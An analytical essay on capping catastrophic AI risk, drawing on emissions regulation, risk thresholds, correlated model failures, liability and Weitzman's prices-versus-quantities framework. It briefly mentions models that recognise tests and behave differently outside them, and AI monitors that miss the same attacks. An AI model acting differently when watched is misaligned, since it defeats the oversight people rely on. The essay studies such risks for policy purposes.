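Capability and scale matter because they make catastrophe more likely, so a regulator could instead limit the probability of catastrophe. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines such limits, which might state, for example, that an AI system must not raise the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The paper describes these risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds, because they refer directly to what people want to avoid, but much harder to evaluate reliably.

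They therefore recommend that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the latter. An invented example shows how the conversion works:

1. A government decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a terrorist attack with a biological weapon.
2. Experts estimate that 20 groups a year attempt such an attack, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI.
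3. Shared among 20 groups, the allowance is 1 in 200,000 for each, so the model may raise a group's chance of success by half.
4. The developer tests how much the model helps people with the hardest steps, and withholds it if the help seems greater than that.

If there are really 200 such groups, the cap would let the model raise each one's chance by only 5%. Nobody knows the number of groups to within a factor of ten, and the second step relies on an equally uncertain guess. The calculation is still worth doing because it lets people see and dispute the assumptions, but a court could hardly fine a company for exceeding a limit based on it.

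Experience corrects such estimates very slowly. Suppose a developer puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year when it is really 5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% if the developer were right and 60% if it were wrong, so such a decade is only weak evidence for the lower figure, and evidence from a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

Aviation regulators work with even smaller probabilities. They want catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, a rate too low to measure on a new aircraft. Engineers instead calculate it from parts they have tested many times and from similar planes that have flown for decades. AI developers have much less evidence to use. A new model may fail in ways the old one could not, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Near misses can help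 developers estimate the risk, but only if somebody notices them, and Anthropic missed its January incident for about seven months.

Companies also gain from low estimates. If the ceiling is 1%, a developer whose honest estimate is 2% can either halve the risk, which may take a year of research, or find more favourable assumptions. Its staff can arrive at 0.9% in good faith by questioning every pessimistic assumption closely and letting the optimistic ones pass. A power station that estimated its own sulphur emissions without a meter would face the same temptation, but an inspector could check its estimate by measuring the emissions.

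Honest errors also cause trouble when several companies each decide for themselves. Suppose a new kind of system is above the ceiling, and each of five developers has a 20% chance of mistakenly judging it to be below. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 67%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. The developer that moves first is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, and its underestimate is likely to be larger when there are more developers.

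A regulator could reduce this problem by pooling the estimates. If nobody could proceed until at least three of the five put the risk below the ceiling, the chance of a mistaken start would drop to about 6%. Pooling would help less if all five relied on the same tests and so made the same mistakes. It would also delay safe systems. Companies under a ceiling can use each safety improvement to scale up further, so an error in the estimate would still matter after years of progress on safety.

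### Anthropic's revised commitment to pause

Another weakness of voluntary limits is that the company that sets one can change it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. The policy set capability thresholds, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend, and required stricter safeguards at each level, but it did not set a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

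In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, which dropped that promise. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and plans for reducing them.

Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Models of competition between developers give this argument some support. But the new condition makes a pause least likely in a close race, when companies have the most reason to cut corners. If two companies both followed the policy and neither had a lead, neither would have to stop, even if both believed the danger was high.

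Legislatures loosen their caps too, as the European Union may soon do with carbon. But the European Commission has to persuade a parliament and 27 governments in public, and the polluters don't get a vote, whereas Anthropic needed only its own approval. The company was at least open about the change, and keeping a promise on paper that it no longer expected to meet would have misled anyone who relied on it. Under a legal ceiling, the company could no longer loosen the limit itself, though the regulator would still depend on the company's staff for most of the evidence about how dangerous its models are.

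## Why catastrophic risk does not add up like emissions

Even if a regulator had a reliable estimate of the risk from every AI system, it would still have to combine those estimates into a total. For carbon dioxide this is easy. The gas mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne from Poland warms the climate as much as a tonne from Spain. If ten power stations each emit a million tonnes, the total is ten million, and one company can sell a permit to another without changing the total. Probabilities of catastrophe don't add this way, and a percentage point of risk from one developer may not be interchangeable with a point from another.

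### Combining the risk from many systems

Suppose several AI systems each have a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe this year, and their failures have nothing to do with one another. The world gets through the year only if all *n* of them stay safe, so

**total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

If ten systems each carry an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. For 100 systems it is 63%, and for 200 it is 87%. Adding the risks would give 10%, 100% and an impossible 200%.

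If this were the only difficulty, a regulator could solve it by issuing permits in units of −ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is a system's risk of causing a catastrophe. The chances of surviving independent systems multiply, so the permits for those systems would add exactly. A developer would need 0.01005 units for a 1% risk and 0.105 for a 10% risk. In Trammell's model, where the probability of survival is e^(−*C*/*S*), the number of units is *C*/*S*.

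Systems may also fail for the same reason, which is the harder problem. If ten companies rely on one flawed training method, a single event could make all their systems fail together. When each system's 1% risk comes entirely from that shared cause, the total risk is also 1%, whether there are ten systems or a hundred. The table shows cases in between, where only part of each system's 1% risk comes from a shared cause.

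| Share of each system's risk that comes from a shared cause | Total risk with 10 systems | Total risk with 100 systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 63% |
| Half | 5.4% | 40% |
| Nine-tenths | 1.9% | 10% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

A regulator that adds up the risks of separate AI systems will never underestimate the total, provided each figure is right for a world that contains all the other systems. *CENTRY* (2026) uses addition within a single AI system, with a risk budget that is the sum of the allowances for data, hardware and models. That is cautious if each part has a risk of its own, but often the risk from one part depends on the others. For example, data about dangerous viruses adds little risk to a weak model and a lot to a strong one. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, instead write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, using the multiplication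 sign only to indicate that the factors interact.

Shared causes of failure make it less likely that at least one system fails, but more likely that all of them fail at once. This matters when developers use AI systems to check one another. If three monitors each miss 10% of attacks independently, all three miss one attack in a thousand. If they miss the same attacks, all three miss one in ten.

### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

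*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

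*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared flaws than they seem, because two good forecasters who each give an event a 10% chance will both be wrong by 90 percentage points if it happens. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

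*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) questions the method of the multiple-choice study, which Nikhil Garg also worked on. Models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When the researchers allowed for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But their correction can also hide real similarity. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, a question that all of them got wrong just appeared to be hard, and the correlation vanished. It came back when they added other companies' models for comparison. They cannot say which reading of the data is right.

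The dispute matters less for the total risk than for the choice of remedy. A situation so hard that every model fails is a shared cause of failure, whether or not the models had similar training. But a greater variety of models would help only against flaws in training, not against situations that are hard for all of them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families may overstate that variety. All of this evidence comes from ordinary questions, so it gives little indication of how often catastrophic failures would coincide.

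### A ceiling per model, per developer or per year

A ceiling on each model's risk works like an intensity standard. Aviation's limit on failures per flight hour has the same form, so if airlines fly twice as much, they can expect twice as many failures even if every aircraft stays within the limit. Ten AI models can each comply with a 1% ceiling and together create a 9.6% risk. A company could also split one general model into ten specialised ones and claim a 1% allowance for each.

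Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a baseline such as the models already on the market. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that absolute risk can rise undetected across the industry if the baseline keeps moving. If a rule allows each release to be 10% riskier than the one before, risk can reach 6.7 times its starting level after 20 releases without any developer breaking the rule.

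*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a developer's risk tolerance as a budget to divide among capabilities. A developer that wanted a better coding model could allocate more of its budget to cyberattack risk and less to other risks. This removes the reason to split models, but the total risk still grows with the number of companies. If each developer independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9% with five developers and 18% with 20. To hold the industry's total at 5%, a regulator would have to shrink every company's budget whenever a new one entered.

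Nuclear regulators faced the same choice with plants made up of several small reactors. *On The Issue of Integrated Risk* (2011) describes one option, which would have divided the existing goal for core damage among the reactors. The US regulator's advisory committee concluded that the goals for public health apply to the site as a whole. In March 2011, three reactors at Fukushima melted down after the same earthquake and tsunami. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments* concludes from this that reactors on one site can affect each other and can need the same emergency staff and equipment at once. Assessing each reactor separately can miss this. AI systems that share the internet are in a similar position, but they have no site boundary that a regulator could use to decide which ones to assess together.

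A yearly ceiling also lets risk build up over time. At 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe is about 40% over 50 years and 63% over a century. To keep the total risk below 10% forever, the ceiling has to keep falling. For example, a ceiling that starts at 5% and halves every year gives a total risk of 9.7%.

This is why Hendrycks and Mazeika emphasize what engineers call nines of reliability. A 99% chance of surviving each year has two nines and implies an average wait of 100 years before catastrophe. At 99.9%, or three nines, the average wait is 1,000 years. Each further nine multiplies the wait by ten, so extra safety stays valuable well past the point where most industries would stop paying for it.

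### Trading permits for risk

Suppose companies A and B build on the same model, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it causes both their systems to fail. Each company holds a permit for a 1% risk, but their combined risk is only 1% because their systems would fail together. A then shuts down its system and sells its permit to company C, whose system has nothing in common with B's. The number of permits hasn't changed, but the total risk has risen from 1% to nearly 2%. The regulator could require C to hold more permits than A did, but the right number would depend on every other system in use and would change with each release.

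Some proposed permit markets for AI would cover computing power instead. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would limit the operations that companies use to serve customers, but would exempt training because limiting it might damage research. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and others in which countries cap total production of robots and computing power and auction the permits.

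Computing operations are as interchangeable as tonnes of emissions, but the danger they create depends on who uses them. In a carbon market, it doesn't matter who buys a permit. In a market for computing power, the highest bidder may be a company that spends little on safety, because it gets more saleable output from each permit. A country that adopted such a market would still need to require safeguards from every buyer.

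### Penalties that nobody can collect

A power company that emits too much can pay a fine and surrender extra permits later. For carbon dioxide, later cuts also repair part of the damage, because warming depends on total emissions over many decades. When an AI developer takes too much risk, usually no harm follows and there is nothing to repair. If a catastrophe does follow, the company and the courts that could make it pay may no longer exist.

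Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if they cannot pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $1 billion by adding a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 billion. But if the company has only $50 billion to lose, its expected liability is $0.5 billion, so it goes ahead. After a large enough disaster, no one could collect even the $50 billion. The company's owners would still lose their own lives or wealth, and in Trammell's model that prospect is the developer's only reason to hold back.

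One answer is to collect the money beforehand. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that governments make developers buy insurance from the state, at a price that rises with their estimated risk. The estimates would come from surveys of experts, including the developers, scored in a way that rewards honest answers. Part of the money would pay for safety research. This scheme doesn't need a court to collect damages after a catastrophe, but if the risk estimate is wrong, the fee will be wrong too.

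*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) bases a different proposal on the nuclear industry. AI developers would have to carry insurance and would be liable, without proof of fault, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Including near misses matters most, because after a near miss there is still somebody to sue and somebody to pay. This helps only if near misses happen before the disaster and people find out about them.

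Hendrycks and Mazeika extend their formula by dividing risk by the ability to cope with an accident. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, that ability might be zero, and they conclude that the risk of such events is infinite. The formula is hard to use this way because it makes every existential risk infinite, so it can't rank a one-in-ten danger above a one-in-a-million danger. They also say that total reliability is impossible, so any cap on risk that permits such systems has to allow some risk.

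Catastrophic AI risk differs from emissions partly in degree. Some climate damage is permanent, such as the loss of a species, and an AI disaster that killed 10,000 people would leave courts and governments intact.

### The least careful developer

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, classified public goods by how people's efforts combine. A public good is one that everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped provide it. If three countries contribute 10, 10 and 2 units of effort, they get 22 units of a good that depends on the total, 2 of one that depends on the smallest contribution, and 10 of one that depends on the largest.

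In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Scott Barrett gives examples of three ways countries' efforts combine. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on total effort. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest country, because the disease can spread again from any place where it survives. Knowing how to make a vaccine depends on the single best effort, since one successful laboratory is enough.

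A country that stays outside a climate agreement does limited harm. If it produces 2% of emissions and everyone else halves theirs, the total falls by 49%. A review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* gives the examples of Monaco and Montenegro, whose emissions are too small to stop other countries from limiting climate change.

Suppose nine AI developers each impose a 1% risk of catastrophe and a tenth imposes 10%, all independently. The total risk is 18%. A rule that cuts the nine to 0.1% each would lower the total to 11%, and if all nine shut down it would still be 10%. Because the chances of survival multiply, safety here is strictly neither a total-effort good nor a weakest-participant good. But the further one developer's risk exceeds the others', the more the outcome depends on that developer.

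An emitter's harm is limited by how much it burns, but a developer with a small share of the world's chips could use them all for one badly controlled system. Whether that system would be dangerous depends on how much computing power a dangerous system needs. If small developers cannot get that much, only a few large companies pose this risk, at least until better algorithms lower the requirement.

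Leakage is also worse for catastrophic risk than for emissions. In the steel example, 40% of the reduction moved abroad and the cap still lowered world emissions. Suppose each unit of scale adds 0.1 percentage points of risk at a careful developer and 1 point at a careless one. A cap that makes the careful developer give up 10 units lowers total risk by about one point. But if 4 of those units move to the careless developer, they add about four points, so total risk rises by about three.

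Somewhat encouragingly, Hirshleifer concluded that people neglect weakest-participant goods less than other public goods, because anyone who slacks off lowers the level for everybody, including themselves. People neglect best-participant goods the most, because each person hopes somebody else will do the work. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports the same pattern in experiments.

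AI developers may not behave this way. Barrett notes that when every other country has eliminated a disease, the last one has a strong reason to follow, because it can then stop vaccinating. An AI developer whose competitors have all slowed down is instead tempted to keep going, because it can take their customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a large enough danger can outweigh this temptation, but only for a firm that believes in the danger.

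Smallpox also offers a precedent for helping the weakest. Some poor countries couldn't afford to eliminate the disease, so others contributed about $98 million to a programme that has saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. Careful AI developers could similarly give away their safety methods, which would help a rival that lacks the knowledge or the money, but not one that doesn't want to slow down.

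The weakest participant would matter less if one careful developer could protect everyone, for instance by using AI to fix software vulnerabilities before somebody else's AI exploits them. Protection would then depend partly on the best participant, and capping that developer's scale could do harm.

### Whether scale can produce safety

Burning more coal doesn't make coal cleaner, but a more capable AI system may help researchers make AI safer. A small extension of Trammell's model shows how much help it would have to give. Suppose safety work grows with scale, so that *S* = *a* × *C*^*b*, where *a* and *b* are constants. Survival depends on *C*/*S*, which becomes

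**C/S = C^(1 − b) ÷ a**

If *b* is 0.5, doubling the scale multiplies this ratio by 1.41, which raises the risk. If *b* is 1, the risk stays the same, and if *b* is 1.5, the ratio falls by 29%. Greater scale therefore makes the world safer only if safety work grows proportionally more than scale does. Nobody has measured *b*. The formula also assumes that the safety work is ready when the system is, but in practice people may have to survive the larger system before the safety work is ready.

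In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of a dozen tests of general ability into one score for each of 26 chat models, and compared it with the models' scores on safety tests. More capable models did better on two common measures of alignment, which might seem to show that scale already produces safety. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The ability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

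Ren and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks mostly measure ability, and that a company could present a bigger model as a safety advance. This seems right for these two measures, since people prefer better answers. Scale can still help with safety, because more capable models make fewer random mistakes. But they can also do more harm if misused, and Anthropic's best-aligned model was also the one it considered riskiest. A benchmark that correlates weakly with ability isn't necessarily good either, because it might measure nothing useful.

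The finding makes a rebound harder to measure. If a developer's safety score rises only because its model became more capable, there was no separate safety gain for the developer to offset by scaling up.

Safety methods can also spread between companies. When one company invents a filter, others can copy it to protect their own users, whereas each power station has to buy its own scrubber. The supply of such knowledge depends on whichever company does best at producing it, so companies may wait for one another to do the work. Each company that adopts the method may also respond by increasing its own scale.

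In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the broadest argument for growth. They argue that stopping technological progress isn't safe if dangerous technology already exists. Further progress can bring technical solutions, and it makes societies richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They find that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero, and may be high.

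Suppose the world already faces a 0.1% risk of catastrophe every year, or 9.5% over a century. A new technology would carry a one-off risk of 2% but halve the yearly risk afterwards. The total over the century would then be 6.8%, so adopting the technology would make people safer, as it would for any one-off risk below 4.9%. The argument therefore supports AI that substantially reduces other dangers at a modest risk of its own. It gives no reason to think that companies will choose the safest speed, because the willingness to pay for safety in the model is that of a planner who weighs everyone's interests.

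### When the extra scale is worth the risk

Extra AI scale benefits developers and their customers, much as extra driving benefits the driver, but everybody shares the risk. Suppose a safety improvement lets a developer either keep its scale and enjoy a lower risk, or expand. Expanding is worthwhile for the world as a whole if

**extra benefit × chance of survival after expanding > added risk × everything at stake**

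An improvement might cut the risk from 2% to 1%, after which a developer could expand until the risk is back at 2%. If everything at stake is worth 100 units, the added percentage point is an expected loss of 1 unit, and the expansion has to bring benefits of at least 1.02 units to make up for it. If it brings 3, a rebound of 100% is the right choice, just as extra driving can be.

If the expansion brings only 0.5 units of benefit, the world loses, but the developer may still gain. Suppose the developer receives 0.1 of those units and has 2 units of its own at stake. Its expected loss is only 0.02, which is less than its gain, so it expands.

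The answer depends heavily on what we count as at stake. Someone who gives weight to future generations might value the stakes at 10,000 units instead of 100, and the expansion would then have to bring 102 units of benefit. The expansion is easiest to justify when it would itself prevent other disasters, because it then adds less risk overall or even reduces it.

A reader of *Notes on risk compensation* suggested that safety researchers and AI companies have similar values and mostly disagree about how large the risk is. Trammell thought their values did differ, for example in how much they care about the distant future. If the reader is right, better evidence about the risk would bring the two sides closer, but if Trammell is right, a developer could accept that evidence and still expand too far.

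Larsen's plan would pay the permit revenue to all citizens, which would spread the benefits of scale more widely. It wouldn't lower the risk, and people who would rather have the safety than the money couldn't opt out.

A rule used in other industries could stop AI developers from using all of each safety gain to scale up. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al.) describes how British nuclear regulation treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between such limits, many industries require operators to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Unlike a plain ceiling, this rule would make an AI developer keep the lower risk after a safety gain unless it could show that doing so meant giving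 up far larger benefits. Critics call the rule vague, and a developer would have plenty of room to argue about what counts as grossly disproportionate.

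## Choosing between caps, prices and safeguards when the danger point is unknown

A regulator weighing the benefits of AI scale against its risks has poor estimates of both. Economists' standard test for choosing a rule in that position comes from Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), which compares fixing the quantity of something with putting a price on it. If the regulator knew every firm's costs, the choice wouldn't matter. In the power station example, where the thirtieth tonne costs $60 to avoid, a cap of 70 tonnes and a tax of $60 a tonne both cut emissions from 100 tonnes to 70. If the regulator has misjudged the costs, the cap still limits emissions to 70 tonnes but at an unexpected price, while the tax results in an unexpected level of emissions.

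### Weitzman's formula

Weitzman measures how much better the price does, on average, by

**advantage of prices = σ²(B″ + C″) ÷ (2C″²)**

- *σ²* is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, the cost of avoiding one more tonne.
- *C″* is the slope of marginal cost. It is positive, because each further tonne costs more to avoid.
- *B″* is the slope of marginal benefit. It is normally negative, because each further tonne avoided does less good.

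A positive result favours the tax, and a negative one the cap. The sign depends only on *B″* + *C″*, so the cap is better when marginal benefit falls more steeply than marginal cost rises.

In the power station example, each tonne costs $2 more to avoid than the one before, so *C″* is 2. Suppose all these costs are equally likely to turn out $20 higher or $20 lower than the regulator expects, so *σ²* is 400. Suppose also that the marginal benefit is $60 when the stations avoid 30 tonnes, so the cap of 70 and the tax of $60 are both the regulator's best guess. The table shows what happens if costs turn out high.

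| | Marginal benefit falls fast (B″ = −6) | Marginal benefit falls slowly (B″ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut, in hindsight | 27.5 tonnes | 22 tonnes |
| Cut under the tax | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Cut under the cap | 30 tonnes | 30 tonnes |
| Loss under the tax | $225 | $5 |
| Loss under the cap | $25 | $80 |
| Advantage of the tax | −$200 | +$75 |

The losses are the same size if costs turn out low, so the last row matches the formula, which gives 400 × (−4) ÷ 8 = −200 in the first case and 400 × 1.5 ÷ 8 = 75 in the second. In the first case the right quantity hardly depends on cost, and the tax lets emissions move too far from it. In the second, every tonne does about the same harm, so it is better to charge for that harm and let the stations respond to their actual costs.

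Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't appear in the formula because it hurts both rules equally. Weitzman makes an exception for cases where costs and benefits move together. If restraint is most expensive when it is most valuable, a tax makes firms hold back least at those times. Suppose that in the second case the marginal benefit is $10 higher whenever costs are $20 higher, and $10 lower whenever they are $20 lower. The tax's advantage then falls by $100, from +$75 to −$25.

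This exception probably applies to AI. A developer gives up the most by holding back when its next system would be unusually capable, and such a system may also be unusually dangerous.

### A threshold in a known place

Suppose a lake dies if emissions exceed 72 tonnes, and lower emissions do it no harm. The marginal benefit of cutting emissions is enormous at 72 tonnes and zero everywhere else, so the marginal benefit curve is as steep as it can be. A cap of 70 tonnes protects the lake whatever the costs. Under a tax of $60, the stations emit 60 tonnes if costs are low and 80 if they are high, so the lake has a 50% chance of dying.

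A tax of $76 would protect it in both cases. But if costs turned out low, the stations would cut 48 tonnes when 28 were enough, and the unnecessary cuts would cost $1,120. Weitzman's own example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aeroplanes. Offering a price per flight would get each flight from whoever could provide it most cheaply, but too few planes might turn up.

### A threshold that could be anywhere

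Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 45 to 95 tonnes, and the lake is worth $3,000. Each extra tonne in that range raises the chance of killing the lake by two percentage points, so it adds $60 to the expected damage. The threshold is as sharp as before, but because the regulator doesn't know where it is, expected damage rises at a constant rate across the range. *B″* is therefore zero, and the formula gives the tax an advantage of $100. A cap of 70 tonnes has a 50% chance of being too loose, and otherwise it is stricter than necessary.

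This is the usual reason for thinking that an unknown threshold weakens the case for a cap, but it depends on the stakes being low enough to justify some risk. If the lake is worth $3 million, each tonne in the range adds $60,000 of expected damage, far more than cutting a tonne costs. The stations should then stay below 45 tonnes, the bottom of the range, where expected marginal damage jumps from zero to $60,000. The cap regains its advantage because the regulator knows where that jump occurs and can set the limit there.

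For AI, the bottom of the range is uncertain too. Today's systems haven't caused a catastrophe, which is some evidence that the danger begins at a larger scale, though we can infer little from this about how much larger. If no level is clearly safe and the stakes are very high, the calculation favours permitting very little additional scale, and the argument over instruments matters less than whether people accept that conclusion.

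Another reason the instrument matters less at high stakes is that a tax of $130 would also keep emissions at or below 45 tonnes. It would waste about $1,100 on average in unnecessary cuts, which is trivial compared with a lake worth $3 million.

### Climate catastrophes

Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, finds the same pattern in a model of the world economy and climate with 13 uncertain quantities. When damage grows with the square of warming, the best carbon tax produces a net gain of $138 billion and the best cap only $20 billion. Pizer then makes damage grow with the twelfth power of warming, so that warming does little harm up to three degrees and destroys the economy above four. The cap now gains over $600 billion more than the tax, but each policy gains over $34 trillion, so the difference is less than 2%. The cap's advantage does not exceed 10% in any version of the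 model. The two policies do equally well when damage is steep enough for six degrees of warming to destroy nearly half of world output.

Pizer also points out that a cap on emissions limits temperature only indirectly. Nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond, so a cap that is safe in the worst case is too strict in most others. A tax has the same problem. A cap on computing power is less directly tied to the danger than a cap on carbon, so this objection applies to it more strongly.

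In his simulations, Pizer assumes the threshold is known to be three degrees. He shows separately that if it might lie several degrees higher or lower, expected damage looks much like the gentle quadratic curve, for which taxes are better. His main results therefore make caps look better than they would if the threshold were uncertain.

They also make taxes look better than they may be. The model contains a finite number of possible futures, so Pizer could find a tax high enough to prevent disaster in all of them, but he concedes that no such tax may exist in reality. He also assumes that the government sets its policy for 50 years and never revises it. *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, by Pizer and Prest, drops that assumption. If firms can trade permits across time and expect the government to update the cap, a series of caps can reach the best outcome in every period. In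 that version of their model, prices are never the better choice. Any limit on AI would need frequent revision, so this later result is more relevant, provided the government revises the limit in the public's interest.

### Extreme outcomes

Weitzman later worried less about the threshold than about how bad the worst outcomes might be. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows that uncertainty about the basic structure of a problem makes extreme outcomes more likely than a simple estimate suggests, even after people learn from data.

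Suppose five measurements average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. On a bell curve with exactly those values, the chance of a result above 5 is about one in 3.5 million. But five measurements are a poor guide to the true spread, and allowing for that raises the chance to about one in 200. We have even fewer measurements for a disaster that has never happened. Weitzman (2010) concludes from examples like this that the main reason to keep greenhouse gases down is to insure against very high temperatures.

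Weitzman's argument supports a strict policy, but a tax can be strict too. A 2013 article from the Cato Institute treats the unlikely but very damaging outcomes as part of finding the right price for carbon. The argument also makes it hard to say how strict to be, since the answer depends on the probabilities of events for which nobody has data. For AI, it gives a good reason to distrust a low estimate of catastrophic risk based on a few years without a catastrophe, but no reason to prefer a cap to a tax that discourages the same amount of scale.

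Uncertainty about nature can favour a price over a cap, as in fisheries where nobody knows how many young fish a given stock will produce. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report a 2002 result of Weitzman's that a tax does better than a catch quota in such cases. Boats stop fishing when fish become too scarce to cover the tax, while a quota lets them keep going in a bad year. AI lacks this check because a developer's costs don't rise as its systems approach a dangerous level.

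### Experiments on agreeing to a limit

A limit that covers several countries also depends on each of them complying. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* explains how a known threshold can help. If each country can see that its own failure to comply would push everyone past the threshold, it complies out of self-interest, because catastrophe is in effect the penalty for breaking the treaty.

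Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 40 groups of ten students at the University of Magdeburg. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost money. Before buying chips, the students proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding.

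Ten groups played each of four versions:

- With a threshold of 150 chips and a loss of €15, eight groups reached the threshold.
- With the same threshold and a loss somewhere between €10 and €20, all ten reached it.
- With a loss of €15 and a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, all ten failed.
- With both the loss and the threshold uncertain, all ten failed.

In the third version the groups proposed an average of 166 chips, pledged about 158 and bought 77.

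The incentives explain the collapse. With a threshold of 150, a student whose nine partners buy 15 chips each can save €6 by buying none, but then loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip that raises the group's total within that range cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. An expensive chip costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to its buyer, €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 that the chip pays. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. Each student therefore gains by buying fewer than 20 chips, even though all ten would be better off if everyone bought 20.

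Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, ask how much uncertainty it takes. In their model, full cooperation can last only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than

**loss per member ÷ (cost of an expensive chip − what it pays the buyer)**

With these payoffs that is 15 ÷ 0.95, or 15.8 chips. They compared five ranges, with 500 students in groups of ten.

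| Possible thresholds (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Cooperation broke down as the range widened from 10 chips to 20, as the formula predicts.

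This seems to be bad news for a limit on AI computing power. Nobody knows the dangerous amount of computing power to within a factor of ten, let alone a few per cent. Governments might agree that a catastrophe must not happen, announce a limit that is too loose, and then exceed it. Research on how bad a catastrophe would be might not help, because the students cooperated without knowing the size of the loss. Research on where the danger begins would help only if it narrowed the range a lot.

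The formula also gives some reason for hope, because the tolerable range grows with the loss. If each student had stood to lose €150, the tolerable range would have been 158 chips wide, and cooperation could have survived even the widest range in the table. A government that thinks an AI catastrophe would destroy its country has far more to lose from the catastrophe than from complying. But if it puts the chance that the danger is real at one in ten, its expected loss is a tenth as large, and it will behave accordingly. The students were also in identical positions, played once for small sums and could not punish anyone, so the experiments show a mechanism but can't forecast how negotiations between the United States and China would go.

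Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing countries' incentives instead of relying on their fear of crossing the threshold. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries outside it. A treaty on oil pollution set technical standards for tankers, and each country had more reason to adopt them as others did. The members of an AI agreement could similarly sell advanced chips only to one another, or admit only audited models to their markets. A country would then gain by joining even if it doubted the danger.

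### Four instruments for AI

The instruments differ most in how they cope with surprises.

| Rule | If AI earns developers more than expected | If algorithms improve faster than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on computing power | Computing power stays at the cap | Capability rises under the same cap |
| Tax on computing power | Developers buy more | Capability rises, and the tax on each result falls |
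| Liability for harm | Developers expand unless expected damages rise too | Developers hold back if they expect more harm and could pay for it |
| Safeguard requirement | Developers expand, with the same safeguards | More capable systems run with the same safeguards |

**A price on computing power** has a drawback that a carbon tax lacks, because developers also need computing power for safety research. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a tax that makes a developer halve its computing power for both safety and performance can raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 80% to 83% if safety gets much harder as performance improves, or lower it to 77% if safety gets only a little harder. A regulator therefore can't tell whether the tax would help without knowing how much harder safety gets.

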